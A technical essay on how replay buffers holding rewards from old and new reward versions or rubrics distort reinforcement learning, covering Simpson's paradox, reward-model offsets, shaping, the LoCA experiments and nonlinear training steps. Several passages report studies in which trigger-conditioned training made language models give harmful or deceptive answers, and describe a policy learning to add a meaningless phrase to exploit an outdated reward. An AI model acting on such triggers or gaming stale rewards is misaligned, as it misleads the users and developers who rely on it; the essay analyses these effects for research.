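Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it informally as a preference that holds in each subgroup but reverses or disappears in the whole population. *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018) gives a medical example in which one treatment works better on both small and large kidney stones, yet patients given the other treatment recover more often overall. This can happen if doctors give the better treatment mostly to patients with large stones, who are less likely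 to recover. In the buffer, the reward version corresponds to stone size.

The reversal can happen even when the shares are closer than 10% and 90%. If the old version's local shares are p_A and p_B, the means are 1 + 9p_A and 9p_B, so B has the higher mean whenever p_B exceeds p_A by more than one ninth, or about 11 percentage points. In general, if the versions differ by a constant c and A is better by g, the threshold is g/c. A reversal therefore takes a smaller difference in shares when A's real advantage is small and the shift between versions is large.

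This can also happen without bad luck, because developers have good reason to make a grader stricter as the policy improves. Ding and colleagues make this point as part of their case for evolving rubrics. An improving policy also takes the better action more often, so most of that action's records are scored under the stricter version, as A's were here.

*Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) describes such a reversal in online marketing. An algorithm divided visitors between two messages and sent more of them to whichever had the higher average response so far. Response rates changed from day to day. After day 8 the algorithm was sending most visitors to message A, although B did better on most days. The mistake then reinforced itself, because the algorithm's choices determined what data it collected next.

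In a replay buffer, whether the mistake corrects itself depends on which reward version gives higher scores. In the example above, a greedy policy takes B, and each new record of B scores 0. If the buffer keeps everything, 327 such records bring B's mean below 1.9 and the policy tries A again. Suppose instead that the old scores were 1 for A and 0 for B, the new scores are 10 and 9, and 90 of A's records are old while 90 of B's are new. The means are again 1.9 and 8.1, but each new record of B now pulls its mean up towards 9, while A's mean stays at 1.9 because the greedy policy doesn't try it. A needs about 700 new records to catch up, which takes about 14,000 steps if the policy tries A on only 5% of them.

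Fiez and colleagues fix this by weighting each day by its total number of visitors, using the same weights for both messages. They estimate the result by dividing each response by the probability that the algorithm would show that message at the time. A message that does better every day then also does better overall.

The same method would work for actions in a replay buffer that stores action probabilities. In the example, the old policy took A 10% of the time and the new one 90%, so each old record of A gets nine times the weight of a new one. The means become 5.5 for A and 4.5 for B, so A is again one point ahead. The usual off-policy correction divides by the same probability, so it would also have this effect, but one-step Q-learning normally omits it. The weighting adds noise, because ten old records now carry half the weight in A's average, which makes it about as noisy as a plain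 mean of 36 records. It also equalises shares only between actions in the same situation, so differences between situations remain.

### Reward models leave the constant open

The two versions in the reversal example differ only by a constant, 9. When the shares are equal, such a constant can't affect a choice between two answers to the same question. A common type of reward model leaves only such a constant undetermined.

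Developers usually train a reward model on human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, which sets the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b at

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(a) − r(b)]))

The reward model's training objective depends only on the difference between the two scores in a comparison. Adding 9 to both scores changes nothing, so training leaves an arbitrary offset free for every prompt, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise*. Two reward models can therefore agree on every comparison even if one scores responses 9 points higher than the other on one prompt and 3 points lower on another. If developers retrain the reward model during a run, the comparisons don't tie the new model's zero point to the old one's. Starting from the old model's weights may keep the drift small, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it.

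Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how such offsets affect the selection of the best 30% of answers from a pool covering many prompts. They subtracted from each answer's score the reward model's average score for a separate set of answers to the same prompt, which leaves the ranking within every prompt unchanged. For six reward models, this replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected answers and lowered the selection's average helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. They pooled scores across prompts rather than reward versions, but in both cases an offset that no comparison can detect changes the outcome.

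The usual benchmark for reward models, accuracy on pairs of answers to the same prompt, does not detect this problem. The researchers also trained small models of their own on human ratings, with and without a term that ties each prompt's average score to its average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the models without the term were slightly more accurate on pairs (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers they selected were rated 0.118 points lower.

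That term suggests protecting a mixed buffer by training reward models on absolute ratings, so that the data determines the level. Another way is to subtract each version's average reward over a fixed set of reference answers to the same question. With A and B as the reference answers, both versions in the example would give A +0.5 and B −0.5, and the local shares would no longer matter. Subtracting averages did harm in *Poolwise* because the task required comparing answers to different prompts. A policy choosing between answers to one question doesn't need to make that comparison.

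### Harmless shaping can become harmful

Potential-based shaping normally leaves the best policy unchanged, because its bonuses cancel out over an episode. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for any fixed potential in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a later result that the guarantee holds even if the potential changes, so the developers can keep improving it throughout training.

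Suppose the old reward version gives the assistant a bonus of 0.5 for searching and takes it back when the assistant answers. The new version has no bonus. With no discounting (γ = 1), each complete run earns the same total under both versions. The total is 0.8 for a summary written after a search, 0.7 for an immediate answer, and 0.6 for passages pasted after a search.

The buffer holds 100 searches, 50 from each version. After the old searches, the assistant wrote 45 summaries and pasted 5 times. After the new ones, it wrote 5 summaries and pasted 45 times. The old version's local share is therefore 50% for searching, 90% for summarising and 10% for pasting.

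| Course of action | Total under either version | Total learned from the mixed buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Search, then summarise | 0.8 | 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60 |
| Answer at once | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Search, then paste | 0.6 | 0.25 + 0.55 = 0.80 |

The order is exactly reversed. Half of the bonus for searching remains in the average. Summarising subtracts 90% of the full bonus and pasting only 10%, so pasting after a search keeps most of the remaining half. With equal shares, the deduction would cancel what remains of the bonus.

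When local shares are unequal, the averaged shaping term generally loses the potential-based form, because its size depends on how often each policy took the action. Ng and colleagues also proved that adding a term of any other form can change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the environment. The result about changing potentials doesn't help, because it concerns a learner that receives the bonus and the repayment in sequence. Bahrpeyma warns that this theorem doesn't by itself cover replayed rewards that a system recomputes afterwards.

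The reversal between A and B is a special case of the same problem. If both actions end the run, a shaping term whose potential is −9 in the current situation and zero at the end adds 9 to each.

### The Local Change Adaptation experiments

The best experimental evidence comes from a test in which the new data covers only one small area. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced this test, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), which draws on neuroscience experiments on whether people and animals plan ahead. The test measures whether a learner that finds out about a reward change in one place changes its behaviour everywhere. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified it. The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, and gives no reward anywhere else.

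1. In Phase 1, T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 a reward of 2. The learner can start anywhere, and the best policy from almost everywhere is to head for T1.
2. In Phase 2, the reward at T1 falls to 1, while T2 still gives 2. The learner now starts only in a small zone around T1, which it can't leave, so all its new data comes from there. Nothing signals that the reward has changed.
3. In Phase 3, the learner can again start anywhere. This checks whether it can learn the new task at all.

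The researchers regularly pause training and test the current policy from starting points elsewhere in the environment. A learner passes if it heads for T2 by the end of Phase 2, without having visited T2 since the change.

The experiments used PlaNet and DreamerV2, two systems that learn a model of their environment from replayed records and use it to decide what to do. Part of that model is a neural network that predicts the reward at each point, so researchers can look directly at what it has learned from a mixture of old and new rewards. The task was to move the tip of a simulated two-part arm onto one of two targets, with only images as input. DreamerV2 trained for a million steps in Phase 1 and 500,000 in Phase 2, and PlaNet trained for 300,000 and 250,000. Each system had five runs.

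One variant kept every record. Both systems failed to adapt in Phase 2, and the reward network overestimated the reward at T1. In Phase 3, neither system reached 80% of the best possible return with any combination of settings. The other variant cleared the buffer at each change and refilled it with 50 episodes of random actions. The reward network then learned the correct value for T1, but its predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong, and both systems again failed to adapt in Phase 2.

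Wan and colleagues describe this as a dilemma. A large buffer causes *interference*, in which old rewards distort what the network learns about the place that changed. A small or freshly cleared buffer causes *catastrophic forgetting*, in which the network trains only on data from one area and loses what it had learned about the others. Outside the zone, the local share of old records is 100%, which is harmless because the rewards there haven't changed. Only the old records of T1 do damage, and neither kind of buffer removes those while keeping the rest.

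*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, measured the effect of this interference on predicted reward. After Phase 2, DreamerV2 with a large ordinary buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, which is the equally weighted average of the old reward of 4 and the new reward of 1. T2 offers only 2, so heading for T1 is the right policy for the averaged reward. Ignoring discounting, it would remain so until old data made up less than a third of the buffer's data at T1. Phase 1 made up 40% of all the steps in this experiment, so it is plausible that about half of the data at T1 was old, though the paper doesn't report the share.

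Averaging may not explain everything. When Wan and colleagues extended Phase 3 for DreamerV2, the agent still didn't leave T1, the worse target. Every visit to T1 adds another score of 1, so a simple average should eventually fall below 2. Either the extension was too short, or something else, such as too little exploration, kept the policy there.

Simpler learners can pass the test. In a small grid world, one of Wan and colleagues' lookup-table methods adapted fully because new scores at T1 overwrote only the entries for T1. A linear method also adapted fully on a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill. It stored past situations for planning but learned rewards only from live experience, and its features overlapped so little that learning about T1 barely affected other places. When the researchers replaced the linear functions with neural networks and trained them from a buffer,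 the method failed at every buffer size they tried.

Stored estimates of future reward can cause similar trouble even where the stored rewards are correct. Van Seijen and colleagues found that MuZero didn't adapt fully either. MuZero stores one of these estimates with each record and uses it in later updates. In Phase 2, the estimates stored outside the zone are still based on T1 giving a reward of 4, and nothing revises them.

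### Deleting old records only where new ones arrive

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues avoid the dilemma with a *local-forgetting buffer*, which deletes the oldest record near each new one, rather than the oldest overall as an ordinary buffer does.

1. At the start of training, the system takes random actions and trains a network to place situations close together if they are one step apart, and further apart otherwise. The network then stays fixed.
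2. When a new record arrives, the buffer finds all stored records whose starting situation lies within a set distance of the new one.
3. If it finds at least N of them, it deletes the oldest. Then it adds the new record.

New data around T1 therefore replaces the old scores for T1, while records from the rest of the environment stay in the buffer. The old reward version's local share falls to zero where the learner is collecting data and remains at 100% everywhere else.

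The first test of this used a neural-network version of Dyna-Q, which learns a model of its environment and trains its Q-values on the model's predictions. It came close to the best possible return in Phase 2 on both the hill-climbing task and a grid world with image inputs. It stored about 30,000 records on the first task and 25,600 on the second, while the best ordinary buffers held 4.5 million and 1.8 million and still failed. A buffer that kept a uniform sample of all history also failed on the hill-climbing task, as one would expect, because it keeps some old scores for T1 and gradually loses records from elsewhere.

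The grid world shows both sides of the dilemma within a single run. With the two largest ordinary buffers, of 900,000 and 1.8 million records, Dyna-Q did nearly as well as possible for part of Phase 2 and then got worse. The authors' explanation is that it did well while new scores dominated at T1 and the buffer still held enough old records from elsewhere, then got worse once the buffer discarded those records too. This explanation fits the smaller buffer. The larger one could hold every record from both phases, so it didn't need to discard any, but by the end only a sixth of its records came from Phase 1, which may have been too few to prevent forgetting.

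PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences, so deleting a record would leave a gap. For these systems, a modified buffer blanks out only the old reward and keeps the rest of the record. They can then keep learning how the arm moves, which hasn't changed, without learning the outdated reward. With this buffer, both systems came close to the best possible return in Phase 2, and DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. With a small ordinary buffer, DreamerV2 also predicted about 1 at T1 but had forgotten the reward at T2. DreamerV2 also passed a harder version in which the targets moved between episodes. All these results are averages over ten runs.

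The tasks were easy in some respects. Random actions were enough to explore them, and on the arm task with fixed targets a goal was only about 25 actions away on average. The authors say the method may need changes for larger problems, or if the dynamics change as well as the reward.

The rule also depends only on situations. In the reversal example, all 200 records share one situation, so the buffer would delete the oldest records regardless of action. If the policy had mostly stopped taking B, the buffer would keep B's old, generous scores for a while, and later hold hardly any records of B.

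A revised rubric poses a more basic problem because it usually changes the scores for every question. In the LoCA test, only the reward at T1 changes, so the old scores from everywhere else are still correct and should be kept. After a rubric change, the local-forgetting buffer would hold current scores for the situations the policy still visits and outdated ones for all the others. If the old rubric was more generous, those other situations look better than they are, and the policy may go back to them and collect new scores that correct the error. But the policy has no reason to return if a harsher old rubric makes them look worse than they are.

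## Does a neural network average conflicting rewards or learn them separately?

A neural network computes each estimate from features of the input, so unlike a lookup table, it has no single entry where conflicting scores must be averaged. Free text also almost never recurs exactly. Two answers to the grapefruit question can both consist of pasted passages yet share few sentences. If the old rubric gave one of them 0.9 and the new rubric gave the other 0.3, a large enough network can fit both scores instead of averaging them.

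The network may blend the scores of similar answers, memorise each score, or learn a feature that separates old records from new ones. If it predicts scores under squared error, the best prediction for an input x is

prediction(x) = P(old | x) R_old(x) + P(new | x) R_new(x)

Here P(old | x) is the fraction of old records among those whose inputs the network cannot distinguish from x. It is a local share, except that the network's features now determine which records are grouped together. R_old(x) and R_new(x) are the mean scores that each version gave within that group. If the features reveal the version, P(old | x) is 0 or 1, and the average reduces to one version's mean score.

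### A phrase that gives away the version

Suppose every old answer begins with "Based on my search" and scored 1, while the new answers lack the phrase and scored 0. Old records make up 75% of the buffer. A network that can't detect the phrase does best by predicting 0.75 for every answer, with an average squared error of 0.19. A network that can detect it predicts 1 for answers with the phrase and 0 for those without, and makes no errors. This second network gives a fresh answer without the phrase 0, the new version's score, even though three quarters of the stored scores are 1.

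When the mark is less reliable, the network goes back to averaging the rewards to some extent. If only 90% of the old answers had the phrase, old answers without it would make up 7.5% of the buffer and new answers would make up 25%. The network would then predict 7.5 / 32.5 = 0.23 for an answer without the phrase.

The policy writes the answer, so it can also choose whether to include the phrase. With the two rubrics used before, a network that detects both the phrase and the kind of answer predicts these scores:

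| Answer | With the phrase | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted passages | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Own summary | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The network predicts the highest reward for pasted passages that contain the phrase, but the current rubric would score them at 0.3. A policy trained on these predictions would learn to paste passages and add the phrase, even though neither rubric rewards the phrase. This could happen even if only a small minority of the records were old. New low scores would eventually correct the predictions, and the phrase would no longer indicate that a record came from the old version.

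If the mark is in the question, the policy can't choose it. For example, developers might change the assistant's standing instructions on the same day as the rubric. The assistant could then learn to paste under the old instructions and summarise under the new ones, and neither behaviour would reflect the average of the old and new rewards.

### Can a network recognise old records?

An older policy's style could serve as the mark. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to identify which model had written a text. Their classifier distinguished the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from its instruction-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy. It picked the right model from four sizes of Qwen2.5 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It could barely distinguish texts that one model had produced with different sampling settings, reaching at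 most 60% against 50% for guessing.

Two snapshots of a policy from the same training run probably fall between these cases. They would be easier to tell apart if the new rubric changed the policy's style, as a penalty for pasting would.

A network may also keep an internal trace of when it learned something. *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) trained a small Llama model on six similar datasets in sequence, each about different people under made-up names. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations could distinguish names in the first dataset from names in the last with about 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all the data mixed together, its accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training with a replay buffer follows a similar order, since the network trains on old records alone before new ones join them. But the trace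 is for names the model has already seen in training, so it might not help with a new input.

A model that can recognise a record's origin won't necessarily use that information, but *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that models often do. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it on many separate batches of data that differ in formatting and phrasing as well as in the behaviour they teach. Murray and colleagues found models that had tied the behaviour to the phrasing. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. For Tülu 3, whose training data is public, the researchers traced many such failures to patterns in particular batches.

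In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment very similar to the example with the phrase. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, half in Spanish and half in French. It answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%, close to the even split in the training data. Then they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half and trained a new model. When asked new questions without that instruction, the new model never answered in Spanish.

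That instruction describes the behaviour, whereas a policy's old style would not. However, a meaningless trigger also worked. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with the trigger in the request and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers when the trigger was present and normal ones otherwise.

When a cue distinguishes the kinds of training data, their proportions can matter little. Training on insecure code alone makes models give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and then asked the models such questions. The cue in this test was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

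| Share of insecure code | Model | Harmful answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Training GPT-4o on more than four times as much insecure code raised its rate of harmful answers when the cue was present by only about an eighth. Simple averaging would predict a much larger increase, as well as harmful answers without the cue.

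Tan, Dubiński and their colleagues trained models to imitate example answers, not to maximise rewards. Their results make it plausible that a network trained from a replay buffer would learn each version's rewards separately, but nobody has shown this directly.

### Memorised scores

A network can still memorise conflicting records one by one when they have no common mark. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to wrong reward labels. They trained models with GRPO on 2,048 questions and, for some fraction of these, replaced the correct answer with the model's own most common wrong answer, so that the checker rewarded the mistake.

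With up to 30% wrong labels, most models did almost as well on separate test questions as with correct labels. Qwen models kept improving on maths and science with up to 70% wrong labels. Llama models on the same subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse when 50% or more were wrong. Llama's training reward on maths followed nearly the same curve at every fraction of wrong labels from 0 to 90%, so the model learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones.

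Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models had learned earlier. Llama often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests memorisation. After they trained a Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked examples of reasoning, it improved even when 70% of the labels were wrong.

This is only a partial guide to mixed buffers. Each question had one label, as if a single reward version had scored all its answers. The wrong answers also followed no common rule, while the correct ones came from shared methods, which is probably part of why Qwen could ignore so many errors. An outdated rubric, by contrast, makes the same mistake on every question. A preference for pasted passages is a simple general rule, so a network could learn it as easily as the preference that replaced it.

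### Do version shares still matter in a large network?

If a network fits every record exactly, the share of records from each reward version can stop affecting its predictions, even on inputs it wasn't trained on. For example, three features can describe whether an answer contains pasted text, an old phrase and a new phrase. The old record has features (1, 1, 0) and a score of 0.9, and the new record has features (1, 0, 1) and a score of 0.3. A linear model predicts a score by multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding the results.

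Start all the coefficients at zero. Each training update then adds a multiple of one record's features, so the final coefficients must have the form

a(1, 1, 0) + b(1, 0, 1)

Only a = 0.5 and b = −0.1 fit both scores, which gives coefficients of 0.4, 0.5 and −0.1. The model therefore predicts 0.4 for a fresh pasted answer with neither phrase. If the system draws the old record three times as often, training takes a different path but reaches the same coefficients, so the prediction is still 0.4. A model without the two phrase features would predict 0.6 if the system drew both records equally often and 0.75 if it drew the old one three times as often.

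Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved this for linear models and extended it to very wide neural networks trained with squared error. If such a network fits all its training data, its final predictions are almost the same however heavily each example counts. This holds even if the examples' weights change during training, as long as each settles at a value above zero. The proof requires that no example's features be a combination of the others', so it doesn't cover an input with two different scores. The network can't fit both scores, so its prediction depends on each score's share of the data, as it does in a lookup table.

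The question became prominent after *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018). Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but for most ratios the effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a theoretical account of why the effect fades once a network can separate its training data.

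A later test, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect of the weights faded, and that L2 regularisation restored some of it only when the classes were balanced. This is consistent with Zhai and colleagues' theory, in which the weights matter again only if regularisation is strong enough to make the fit to the training data clearly worse.

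These results cast doubt on schemes that keep old scores in the buffer but give them less weight as they age. However, most systems probably don't reuse each record enough times for the weights to stop mattering. If a system trains on 32 records after every four new ones, a first-in, first-out buffer discards each record after an average of eight draws, far fewer than the 1,000 passes in Byrd and Lipton's experiment. The risk is greater when a system reuses a small or frozen buffer many times.

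A network with too little capacity to fit all its data may learn almost nothing from a dataset that makes up less than a critical share of the total. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) found this threshold effect in language models and explains that, below the critical share, a small model reduces its total error more by using its capacity for other data. A new rubric with few records could similarly have almost no influence at first, rather than influence in proportion to its share.

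### Traces of labels that no longer apply

Early labels can affect a network long after developers correct them. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues trained an image classifier on labels that were all wrong at first (*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). They corrected some of the labels after each pass through the data, until all were right after 1,000 passes, and then trained for another 1,500. The classifier's final error on the training images was 0.20%, almost the same as the 0.17% of a network that had only seen correct labels, but its error on new images was 19.2%, compared with 14.8% for the other network.

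Igl and colleagues propose that a network reuses features it has already learned if they are useful enough, even if better ones exist. They tested this by training networks on partly wrong data and then on correct data. Features that initially supported about 60% accuracy on the correct task did lasting harm, while nearly useless features, at about 30%, did little. If rewards work the same way, an old rubric could have a more lasting effect when it is moderately revised than when it is completely replaced. Training a fresh network to copy the old network's predictions on the training images reversed the damage, and the fresh network did as well on new images as one that had never seen wrong labels.

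Dubiński and colleagues found a similar trace in language models. They trained models on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations. The models behaved well on standard questions but still gave harmful answers to prompts with cues from the code.

### Situations that no record covers

Many reward functions can fit a buffer equally well and disagree about situations it doesn't cover. Suppose every old answer was long, contained a certain phrase and scored 1, while every new answer was short, lacked the phrase and scored 0. A reward for length and a reward for the phrase both fit these records perfectly. A linear model whose weights start at zero gives each feature half the credit, so it predicts 0.5 for a long answer without the phrase. If its input represents the phrase with a 2 instead of a 1, the phrase gets 80% of the credit and the prediction falls to 0.2. The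 records are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the model's inductive biases.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a trained agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training is vulnerable to this when situations that distinguish the wrong goal from the right one are rare. If only 1% of training situations distinguish them and rewards lie between 0 and 1, pursuing the wrong goal lowers average reward by at most 0.01.

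In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured which goals agents adopt in such cases. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained some of them to reach a different target. After training, they placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, with 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs.

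A single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices, predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape usually affected the choices more than colour did. In the researchers' fitted model, an agent with no earlier preferences that trains on red crosses assigns about two thirds of the value to shape and one third to colour. Training rewarded both features equally, because every target was a red cross.

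Agents also continued to favour features of their first target after the second stage of training, even when the second target didn't share them. When both targets were red, for example, the second stage strengthened the preference for red, and the agent learned much less about the new shape. A model that used the full training history predicted 87.71% of the agents' preferences, compared with 77.28% for a model that used only the last stage. A model that used the full history but ignored the order of the stages did almost as well (87.10%), so the agents chose much as if they had trained on both rewards at once.

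These agents were small image networks trained in simple mazes, with only one training run each. None used a replay buffer, so no first-stage records remained during the second stage, yet the old goal still helped determine which objects the agents preferred. A low version share is therefore weak evidence that an old reward has stopped influencing behaviour in situations the buffer doesn't cover.

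## Which steps of a training algorithm replace the average with something else?

Even a network that blends old and new scores may not settle on their weighted mean, because many training algorithms put the scores through a nonlinear step. A step preserves the average if applying it before averaging gives the same result as applying it afterwards. Adding the same constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same constant, preserves the average. Clipping, taking logarithms and dividing each group of scores by its own spread do not preserve it.

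### Absolute error and the Huber loss

Suppose 60% of the scores for an answer are 1 and 40% are 0. Minimising squared error moves the estimate to the mean, 0.6, because each score pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance. Minimising absolute error moves it to the median, 1, because each score pulls equally hard at any distance and more scores lie above the estimate than below it. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) state both results for replay buffers in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*.

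Under absolute error, the version with the smaller share has no influence. In the grapefruit example, the estimates are 0.9 for pasting and 0.6 for the summary while the first rubric has more than half the records. When its share falls below 50%, they jump to 0.3 and 0.8. With averaging, the preference would switch to the summary earlier, when the first rubric's share fell below 62.5%.

Deep Q-learning systems often use the *Huber loss*, which works like squared error up to a threshold κ and like absolute error beyond it. In the first example, each 0 then pulls the estimate q down by at most κ, while each 1 near the estimate pulls it up by 1 − q. The pulls balance when

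0.6(1 − q) = 0.4κ

so q = 1 − 2κ/3 for any threshold up to 0.6. With a higher threshold, neither error exceeds it at the mean, and the estimate is 0.6. The usual threshold is 1, so scores between 0 and 1 average normally. If the same rubric used a scale from 0 to 10, that threshold would give an estimate of 9.33 instead of the mean, 6.

These calculations cover only cases where no rewards come later. When later rewards matter, the target moves as the Q-values change. In *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions*, Patterson, Liao and White (2022) point out that the usual update then minimises no known loss, and they say that where it settles is an open question. They propose averaging the errors for each situation first, then applying the Huber function to the result. In a lookup table, this has the same solution as squared error, because the average error is zero at the same point. The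 method would therefore still learn the average from a mixed buffer. It is harder to run because the average error can't be computed from a single record, so the algorithm has to learn a separate estimate of it.

### Clipped and transformed rewards

DQN, which learned to play dozens of Atari games with one set of training settings, clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points, which DQN counts as 1 (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*). If every non-zero reward is larger than 1, clipping makes the goal to collect rewards as often as possible rather than to get the highest total, according to *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019).

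In a mixed buffer, clipping changes each version before the averaging takes place. The effective reward becomes

w₁ clip(R₁) + w₂ clip(R₂)

Suppose the second grapefruit rubric uses a scale from 0 to 10 and gives pasting a 3 and the summary an 8. With 75% of records from the first rubric and 25% from the second, the average reward is 1.43 for pasting and 2.45 for the summary. Clipping rewards at 1 reduces both of the second rubric's scores to 1. The averages are then 0.93 for pasting and 0.70 for the summary, and pasting's stays higher as long as any records from the first rubric remain.

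Developers clip rewards because training can fail when they are very large or very small. In a simple chain of nine situations, Hessel and colleagues found that an ordinary learner's performance fell quickly as the scale of the rewards moved away from 1. Pop-Art, a method by van Hasselt and colleagues, solves this without clipping. It subtracts a running mean from every training target and divides by a running standard deviation. When these statistics change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that predictions on the original scale stay the same. At any moment, all versions' scores go through the same linear transformation, so the learner still fits their average.

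A nonlinear transformation can also be a deliberate choice. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) transforms each of several rewards before summing them, and finds that the sum acts like a logical AND, so an answer needs good scores on all of them. With logarithms, for example, an answer that scores 0.9 and 0.1 ranks below one that scores 0.45 twice (a mean logarithm of −1.20 against −0.80), even though its mean score is higher. Training on a buffer of log scores would favour answers that no reward version had scored badly.

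### Drawing records by the size of their error

Prioritised experience replay draws a record more often if the current estimate is far from its target. Suppose 75% of the scores for an answer are 0 and 25% are 1. The chance of drawing a record is proportional to its error, and the algorithm makes no correction for this. At an estimate of q, each 0 has an error of q and each 1 has an error of 1 − q. With squared error, the size of an update is also proportional to the error, so the error counts twice, once in how often the algorithm draws the record and once in how far the record moves the estimate. The pulls balance when

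0.75 × q × q = 0.25 × (1 − q) × (1 − q)

Taking square roots gives q / (1 − q) = √(1/3), or about 0.577. The estimate therefore settles near 0.37 instead of 0.25.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove a general version. If the chance of a draw is proportional to the error raised to the power α, and the usual correction has exponent β, then training with squared error has the same expected direction as uniform draws with a loss equal to the error raised to the power

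2 + α − αβ

In the example, α is 1 and β is 0, so the algorithm in effect minimises the cubed error. With absolute error, the formula starts from 1 instead of 2.

| Loss | Chance of drawing a record | Equivalent power | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Equal for all | 1 | 0 |
| Absolute | Proportional to error | 2 | 0.25 |
| Squared | Equal for all | 2 | 0.25 |
| Squared | α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 2.36 | 0.31 |
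| Squared | Proportional to error | 3 | 0.37 |

The second row shows that two departures from the average can cancel out. Minimising absolute error on its own gives the median, but it gives the mean when samples are drawn based on their error.

As the power rises, the estimate moves towards the midpoint between the two scores, so error-based sampling gives the rarer version more weight than averaging would. With cubed error, a version's weight is proportional to the square root of its share. In the grapefruit example, the summary then overtakes pasting when the first rubric's share falls to about 74%, earlier than under averaging. Later, when the old rubric's records become the rarer ones, the same rule favours them. If they make up only 1% of the records for an answer, they still carry about 9% of the weight.

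Fujimoto and colleagues correct the distortion with LAP, which uses the Huber loss and gives every record a priority of at least 1. Records with errors below 1 are then all equally likely to be drawn, so scores between 0 and 1 average normally. On a simulated humanoid robot, TD3, a standard algorithm, had an average return of 6,438 with uniform replay, 5,629 with ordinary prioritised replay and 7,856 with LAP. Uniform replay with an equivalent loss reached 8,266. On this task, the improvement came from the loss, not from which records the system drew. On ten Atari games, the choice of records seemed to matter more, since the equivalent loss did worse than ordinary prioritised replay on six. All of these runs used one reward version.

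### Replay that favours large advantages

Yoo and colleagues apply a similar idea to GRPO. They sample answers from the buffer with probability proportional to the square root of the absolute advantage. Each batch contains all the fresh answers plus half as many replayed ones.

Answers with rare outcomes have the largest advantages. In a group of eight answers with one correct, the correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. In a fresh batch, these advantages sum to zero. In replay, the correct answer is 2.65 times as likely to be drawn as each wrong one, so the total push towards it is 2.65 times the total push away from the seven others. The usual correction, which at full strength would undo this preference, is deliberately omitted, and the paper acknowledges that the result is not the ordinary GRPO objective.

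The experiments used three sizes of Qwen3 model, trained on mathematics problems. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was higher than with ordinary GRPO by 0.61 percentage points for the smallest model, 0.60 for the middle one and 1.66 for the largest of the three, which has 4 billion parameters. The 1.66-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation across that model's three runs, which was 2.25 points. A single run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed no gain.

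The limit on age also mattered. These results come from single runs with the middle model. "Solved at least once" means solved within 8 or 16 attempts, depending on the benchmark.

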